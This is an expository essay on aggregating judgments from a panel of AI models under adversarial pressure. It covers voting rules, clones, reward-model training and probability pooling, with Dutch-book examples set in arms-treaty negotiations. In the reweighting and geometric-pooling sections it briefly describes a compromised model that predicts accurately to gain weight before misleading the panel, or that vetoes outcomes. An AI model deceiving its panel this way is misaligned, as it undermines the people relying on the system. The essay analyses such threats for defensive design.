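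The other three rules still choose x, because x beats both y and z by three votes to two. An offer that beats every other offer in a majority vote is a *Condorcet winner*, and Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and maximal lotteries always choose it when one exists. To defeat x under these rules, the neighbour needs an offer that a majority prefers to x, so a slightly worse version of y is not enough.

Some theorists nevertheless defend Borda. In the encyclopedia's example, 21 voters choose between four candidates. C beats each of the others head to head, but beats B by only 11 votes to 10, while B beats D by 21 to 0. Borda elects B with 44 points to C's 38, and its defenders argue that a victory as large as B's over D should count for something. But B's win depends on D, whom no voter ranks first. Without D, C would win by 24 points to 23. This is perhaps acceptable in an ordinary election, but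 it is a serious weakness when someone who wants B to win can nominate D.

Developers can also use Borda scores without choosing to. According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard way of training a reward model ranks a set of answers exactly by their Borda scores, if there is enough data and the model can give each answer any score. Developers often first reduce the raters' judgments on each pair to a majority verdict. The ranking then depends on how many pairwise majority votes each answer wins, and x would have stayed ahead of y.

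### Near-copies

An opponent can also submit several versions of the same offer. Options are *clones* if no voter ranks any other option between them, as with y and z in the decoy example. A rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes whether any option outside the group wins, or whether one of the clones wins.

Under plurality voting, clones hurt each other's chances by splitting the vote. In the 1934 election for governor of Oregon, the Democrat won although two Republicans had about 60% of the vote between them (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025, *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*). The economist Nicolaus Tideman, who introduced the idea of clones in 1987, recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. Berker and colleagues note that clones are much easier to create when the candidates are drafts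 of a text or AI outputs, since anyone can change a few words.

The decoy above doesn't change the winner under Kemeny's rule, but some sets of clones do. Suppose the neighbour wants z and adds three copies of the offer x, and all seven models rank the four versions of x next to each other in the same order. To rank every version of x above z, Kemeny's rule must now overrule four comparisons with a margin of one vote each, for a total of four votes. Ranking z above y overrules a margin of only three votes, so the rule puts z first, as the neighbour wanted.

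Ranked pairs compares majorities one at a time, so repeating a narrow majority doesn't help. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), Tideman designed ranked pairs because the single transferable vote was the only well-known rule he found to be independent of clones. With a single winner, the single transferable vote is instant-runoff voting, which can eliminate a Condorcet winner.

Ties are a weakness of ranked pairs. If the rule returns every option that wins under some way of breaking ties, it is no longer independent of clones. Breaking ties by one fixed model's ranking restores that independence but gives that model more influence than the others. This is a minor drawback for a panel of models, provided the opponent doesn't control the tie-breaking model.

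Even a rule that is independent of clones can choose the wrong clone. In an example from Berker and colleagues, the single transferable vote elects one of two clones although nine of the twelve voters prefer the other. A negotiator could exploit this by submitting two nearly identical treaties, one with an extra clause. Berker and colleagues prove that ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaking voter avoids the problem, because it chooses the clone it would have chosen from the clones alone.

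Exact duplicates don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-copy can change the result, however close the resemblance. Suppose x beats y by four votes to three, so x wins for certain. The neighbour then adds a copy of x with one word changed. One of the four models that prefer x to y ranks y between the two versions, so y beats the copy by four to three. If the copy also beats the original by four to three, the three options form a cycle and the lottery gives y a one-third chance. Ranked pairs doesn't help, because all three majorities are equally narrow. The guarantee for clones doesn't apply, because two versions with y ranked between them aren't clones by the strict definition.

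For reward models, Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Someone has to decide how to measure resemblance, and the repair is meant for copies that raters like about equally, whereas the decoy z was clearly worse than y. Even if y and z shared the weight of a single offer, y's Borda score would still be higher than x's (0.575 against 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1).

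### Lotteries in training

Researchers have recently used lotteries to train language models on cyclic preferences. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero et al., 2025) proposes training a model to give its answers with the probabilities of a maximal lottery. A related method, Nash learning from human feedback, has two models compete to produce the answer that raters are more likely to prefer. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no other constraints, this method produces exactly a maximal lottery.

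Liu and colleagues prove that a model fully trained in this way mixes answers exactly when no answer beats all the others. If there are no ties, it mixes at least three, because with only two, one would beat the other. Under the same conditions, a model trained on a reward score tends to give a single answer even when the preferences are cyclic.

The judges can be language models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, had such judges compare answers on several criteria separately, which reduced the number of cycles but didn't eliminate them. They then trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to do well against similar models even on their weakest criterion. These models were better at following instructions and at general chat than models trained by the other methods tested.

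These results support lotteries as a way to train a model, but none of the experiments had an opponent who proposed options to a panel. A government that has to sign one treaty may also find a random choice hard to defend in public. Ranked pairs seems better when the panel has to give reasons, because the government can at least name the majority it overruled and explain that this majority was the narrowest in the cycle.

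### Averages and medians

Probabilities raise a similar problem. Suppose three models estimate how likely the neighbour is to accept a treaty, reject it or ask for more time.

| | Accept | Reject | More time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |

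Each model's probabilities are coherent, but the medians add up to only 0.9. If the panel sells tickets at those prices, an opponent can buy one on each outcome for a total of 0.90 and is certain to collect 1.

Averaging, also called *linear pooling*, doesn't have this problem. If every model's probabilities add up to 1, so do their averages. Averaging also preserves the other requirements of coherence, such as giving "both are true" no more probability than either statement alone. But one model can move an average by exaggerating, as with the estimates of launcher numbers. The median protects the panel from one dishonest member but exposes it to a Dutch book.

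*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses linear pooling in a system that decides when to ask a human for help. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated multiple-choice questions, and each gave a probability for every answer. The system averaged these probabilities and kept the answers above a threshold. The researchers had set the threshold using questions with known answers, so that the kept answers would include the correct one at least 95% of the time. The system acted without a human only if exactly one answer remained. When all three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer, it referred the question to a human 82% of the time. Simple cut-offs on the average probability caught about as many of these errors, but without the 95% guarantee.

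The guarantee assumes that new questions are like those used to set the threshold. An opponent breaks this assumption by searching for questions on which the models are confidently wrong.

### Repairing a routed system

Averaging requires every model to answer every question. A routing system saves money by asking only one model per question, so it needs another way to make the answers coherent. *Projection*, the mathematical repair that Kotawala tested, moves the probabilities to the nearest coherent set.

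Suppose an image model gives p (launchers moved) a probability of 0.8, a legal model gives r (the accord forbids this) 0.7, and a general model gives q (there was a breach) 0.3. Since q is true exactly when p and r both are, its probability can't be lower than 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. Using tickets that pay 1 if the proposition is true, an opponent could sell the system one on p and one on r for a total of 1.50, and buy one on q for 0.30. The opponent would collect 1.20 and owe at most 1 after any payout on q, for a profit of at least 0.20.

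The probabilities violate the requirement by 0.2. Projection divides this equally among the three questions, lowering p and r by 0.067 each and raising q by the same amount:

p = 0.733, r = 0.633, q = 0.367.

Now p + r − 1 equals q, and the sure profit is gone.

Kotawala shows that checking each model separately is enough only if no logical connection runs between questions that belong to different models.

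Projection also improves accuracy if the list of connections is correct. In Kotawala's example about stock market debuts, where the distance from coherence was 0.75, projection lowers the total squared error by 0.75² = 0.5625, whichever of the four outcomes happens. When the answers are connected by inequalities, as with p, r and q, the error falls by at least the squared distance.

If the list is wrong, projection can make the forecasts worse. In Kotawala's data, it clearly improved accuracy for three of the four kinds of connection, but the gain for "at least one is true" was small enough to be due to chance. Kotawala thinks this is because some recorded answers didn't fit the connection the program assumed.

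Projection also spreads one model's mistake to the others. In the arms case it lowers the image model's estimate for p even if that model is right and only the general model is wrong. A system could reduce this by adjusting the less reliable models' answers more, but that requires knowing which models are less reliable.

### When news arrives

A panel whose prices are coherent at every moment can still lose money over time. Suppose the models estimate the probability that inspectors get into the zone by March (E) and the probability that, if they do, they find launchers (H). Model 1 assigns 0.9 to E and 0.9 to H given E. Model 2 assigns 0.1 to each.

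The average probability of E is 0.5. For E and H together, model 1's probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and model 2's is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the average is 0.41. The panel's probability of H given E is therefore

0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82.

This is also its price for a conditional ticket, which pays 1 if the inspectors find launchers and refunds the price if they never get in.

Now suppose the inspectors get in. Model 1 gives H a probability of 0.9 and model 2 gives it 0.1, matching their earlier conditional probabilities. The panel averages the two and quotes 0.50.

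An opponent that expects this sells the panel the conditional ticket for 0.82 and buys it back for 0.50 if E happens. It makes 0.32 in that case and nothing otherwise. To make a profit either way, it also buys 0.32 of a ticket on "not E" at the panel's price of 0.50 per ticket, which costs 0.16.

| Opponent's profit | E happens | E doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket | +0.32 | 0 |
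| Side bet on "not E" | −0.16 | +0.16 |
| Total | +0.16 | +0.16 |

The opponent makes 0.16 per conditional ticket without knowing anything about inspectors or launchers. Neither model has revised its probabilities unreasonably. The price of 0.82 gives model 1 most of the weight, because E is much more likely if model 1 is right, but the panel returns to equal weights once E has happened.

Projection has the same weakness. In the stock market example, the repaired probabilities are 0.525, 0.225, 0.125 and 0.125. If the fourth outcome becomes impossible, the first should rise to 0.525 / 0.875 = 0.60. But if the other three specialists keep their answers of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, projection gives the first outcome only 0.567.

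### Reweighting by predictive success

One solution is to change the models' weights as evidence comes in. The program multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. After E, model 1's weight is proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and model 2's to 0.5 × 0.1, so the new weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The panel's probability of H is then

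0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

the same as the conditional price, and the opponent makes no profit.

The drawback is that a few events can leave a model with almost no influence. After two surprises of this kind, model 1 has 81 times as much weight as model 2, even if model 1 was only lucky. The program in effect assumes that one of the models is right about everything and tries to identify it. A compromised model could predict accurately for weeks to gain weight before misleading the panel. The program also needs each model's probability for every piece of news in advance, which is hard to provide when the news is a long diplomatic letter.

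### Geometric pooling

*Geometric pooling* avoids the problem without changing the weights. It multiplies the models' probabilities for each complete case instead of adding them. With two models, the program takes the square root of each product, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| Case | Model 1 | Model 2 | Square root of product | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors get in and find launchers | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1875 |
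| Inspectors get in and find none | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.1875 |
| Inspectors don't get in | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.625 |

Before the news, the panel's probability of H given E is 0.1875 / 0.375 = 0.50. After the news, the models' probabilities for H are 0.9 and 0.1, and pooling them also gives 0.50. The results match because learning E only removes the third case and rescales the rest, and the program can do this before or after it multiplies without changing the result.

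However, the result depends on how the program divides up the cases. In the table, the panel's probability that the inspectors get in is 0.375. If the program had asked the models only whether the inspectors would get in, without mentioning launchers, their probabilities would have been 0.9 and 0.1, and the panel's 0.5. An opponent could buy a ticket at 0.375 in one session and sell it at 0.50 in another, for a sure profit of 0.125. To prevent this, the system has to use one fixed list of cases for every question, which is hard when users can ask anything.

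A single model, such as a compromised one, can also veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. The product is then zero whatever probabilities the others give, and no later evidence can raise it. Setting a minimum probability, such as 1%, limits the damage. The protection holds only if all the models receive the same evidence and revise their probabilities as they said they would. If one model reads a report that the others haven't seen, pooling before and after the evidence arrives can again give different prices.

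Reweighting seems the more practical of the two for most systems, because the price then doesn't depend on how someone divides up the cases. A system that trades only occasionally could instead keep equal weights and use the ledger described earlier to refuse any purchase or sale that, combined with its previous trades, would guarantee a loss.

### Pooling beliefs and values

Pooling is harder when the models disagree both about which offers are better and about what will happen than when they disagree about only one of these.

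Suppose model 1 handles trade and assigns a 90% probability to the launchers being gone by March, while model 2 handles security and assigns 10%. The neighbour offers to administer a deal. If the launchers are gone by then, 10 million euros moves from the security budget to the trade budget, and if they are still there, 10 million moves the other way. The neighbour charges a fee of 1 million euros, half from each budget.

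Each model's probabilities give its own budget an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 7.5 million, so both models would accept the deal. But if the government pools beliefs and values separately, by averaging the models' probabilities and valuing both budgets equally, it rejects the deal, because the deal would only move money between its own accounts and incur 1 million in fees.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this problem is general. A rule that pools the members' probabilities separately from their utilities (numbers for how much they value each outcome) can't respect every unanimous preference between actions unless it is a dictatorship. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the problem remains when probabilities and utilities are pooled together. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, a group with one coherent set of probabilities and one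 set of utilities either has to follow a single member to respect unanimity or can't respect it at all.

Pooling utilities also requires a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that Arrow's impossibility returns if each member's utilities have their own scale, even if they measure how strongly that member prefers one option to another. One model's 8 out of 10 then can't be weighed against another's. Engineers can set a common unit for models more easily than governments can for citizens, for example by telling every model to value outcomes in euros.

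One solution is to override some unanimous preferences. The two models agree on the deal only because they disagree about the launchers, which is the kind of agreement Mongin calls spurious. Refusing the deal also protects the government from exploitation, since the deal would cost it 1 million whatever happened.

In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch instead keeps unanimity and gives up the idea that the group has a single set of beliefs and fixed values. He asks how a machine serving two people with different beliefs must act so that no other policy looks better to both of them. It must judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs and, as evidence comes in, give more weight to the interests of whoever predicted it better. This is the same rule as reweighting by predictive success, except that the weights now apply to values too.

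Each person can accept this in advance, because each expects to be the better predictor. In the example, trade and security start with equal weight. If the launchers leave, the weights become 0.9 for trade and 0.1 for security, and if they stay, the weights are reversed. The government can then move money between the budgets itself, so it has no reason to pay the neighbour to do it.

Critch's answer suits people who would otherwise refuse to share a machine, but it is a strange way for a government to set priorities. A bad forecast about launchers from the security model doesn't make security less important. The neighbour also decides whether the launchers leave, so it can choose which of the two models gains influence over the government's priorities.
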